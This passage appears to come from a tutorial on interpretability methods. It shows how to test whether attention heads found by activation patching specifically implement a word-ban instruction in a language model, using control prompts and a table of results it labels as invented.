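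The counts also exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they implement the same algorithm in slightly different places. The many Pythia circuits, for example, seem to do the same thing. But showing that known alternatives are equivalent doesn't prove that there are no others. Researchers studying why a language model follows or breaks a rule can realistically show that their explanation does better than particular rivals, but not that it is unique.

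### A test for one rule

The ten heads from the start of this section can serve as an example. Suppose the researcher found them by patching prompts with the wording "Do not use the word Paris" and similar bans on other words. Testing them requires new questions, new forbidden words and the following comparisons:

- **Mention-only prompts.** "Here you see the word Paris" replaces the ban. Copying the heads' outputs from this prompt into the one with the ban removes the effect of the ban but keeps the word. Patches between two mention-only prompts with different words should change little.
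- **Paraphrases.** The ban appears in wordings that played no part in finding the heads, such as "Avoid saying Paris" and "Paris is off limits".
- **Unrelated rules.** Other prompts ask for lower case, exactly three words or an answer in French. The patch comes from a matching prompt with a neutral sentence in place of the rule.
- **Random patches.** The researcher patches ten random heads from the same layers in the same way.
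- **Kept and broken runs.** The researcher sorts the runs with the ban by outcome and compares questions on which the forbidden word had a similar logit without the rule.

These are invented results for the share of answers that break the rule:

| Rule | No patch | Random heads | The ten heads | Difference between patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, original wording | 20% | 23% | 62% | 39 points |
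| Ban, new wordings | 22% | 24% | 58% | 34 points |
| Lower case | 10% | 12% | 51% | 39 points |
| Exactly three words | 30% | 32% | 68% | 36 points |
| Answer in French | 5% | 7% | 44% | 37 points |

The heads are not specific to bans, because patching them disrupts every rule about equally. If they were specific to bans, the last three differences would be close to zero. The heads probably carry instructions in general, or something else that all these rules need. From the first two rows alone, they would seem to be the mechanism for bans, since patching them has a large effect, patching random heads does almost nothing, and the result holds for new wordings. With 200 answers per cell, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

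The heads might still explain why the model breaks the ban on some questions. To check, the researcher would measure how much the patch raises the forbidden word's logit relative to the best permitted answer, both in runs where the model kept the ban and in runs where it broke it. If the rise were 2.6 in the kept runs and 2.4 in the broken ones, the heads would have nearly the same effect in both, so something else would have to cause the violations. A rise of only 0.4 in the broken runs, compared with 2.6 in the kept ones, would suggest that the heads had failed to respond to the ban.

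The researcher should also repeat the search for heads on several new samples of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. If another search finds ten different heads, the researcher can patch both sets on the same prompts. If the two sets had similar effects on every rule and wording, that would suggest they belong to the same mechanism. If the new heads affected only the bans, they would be better candidates for the mechanism behind this particular rule.
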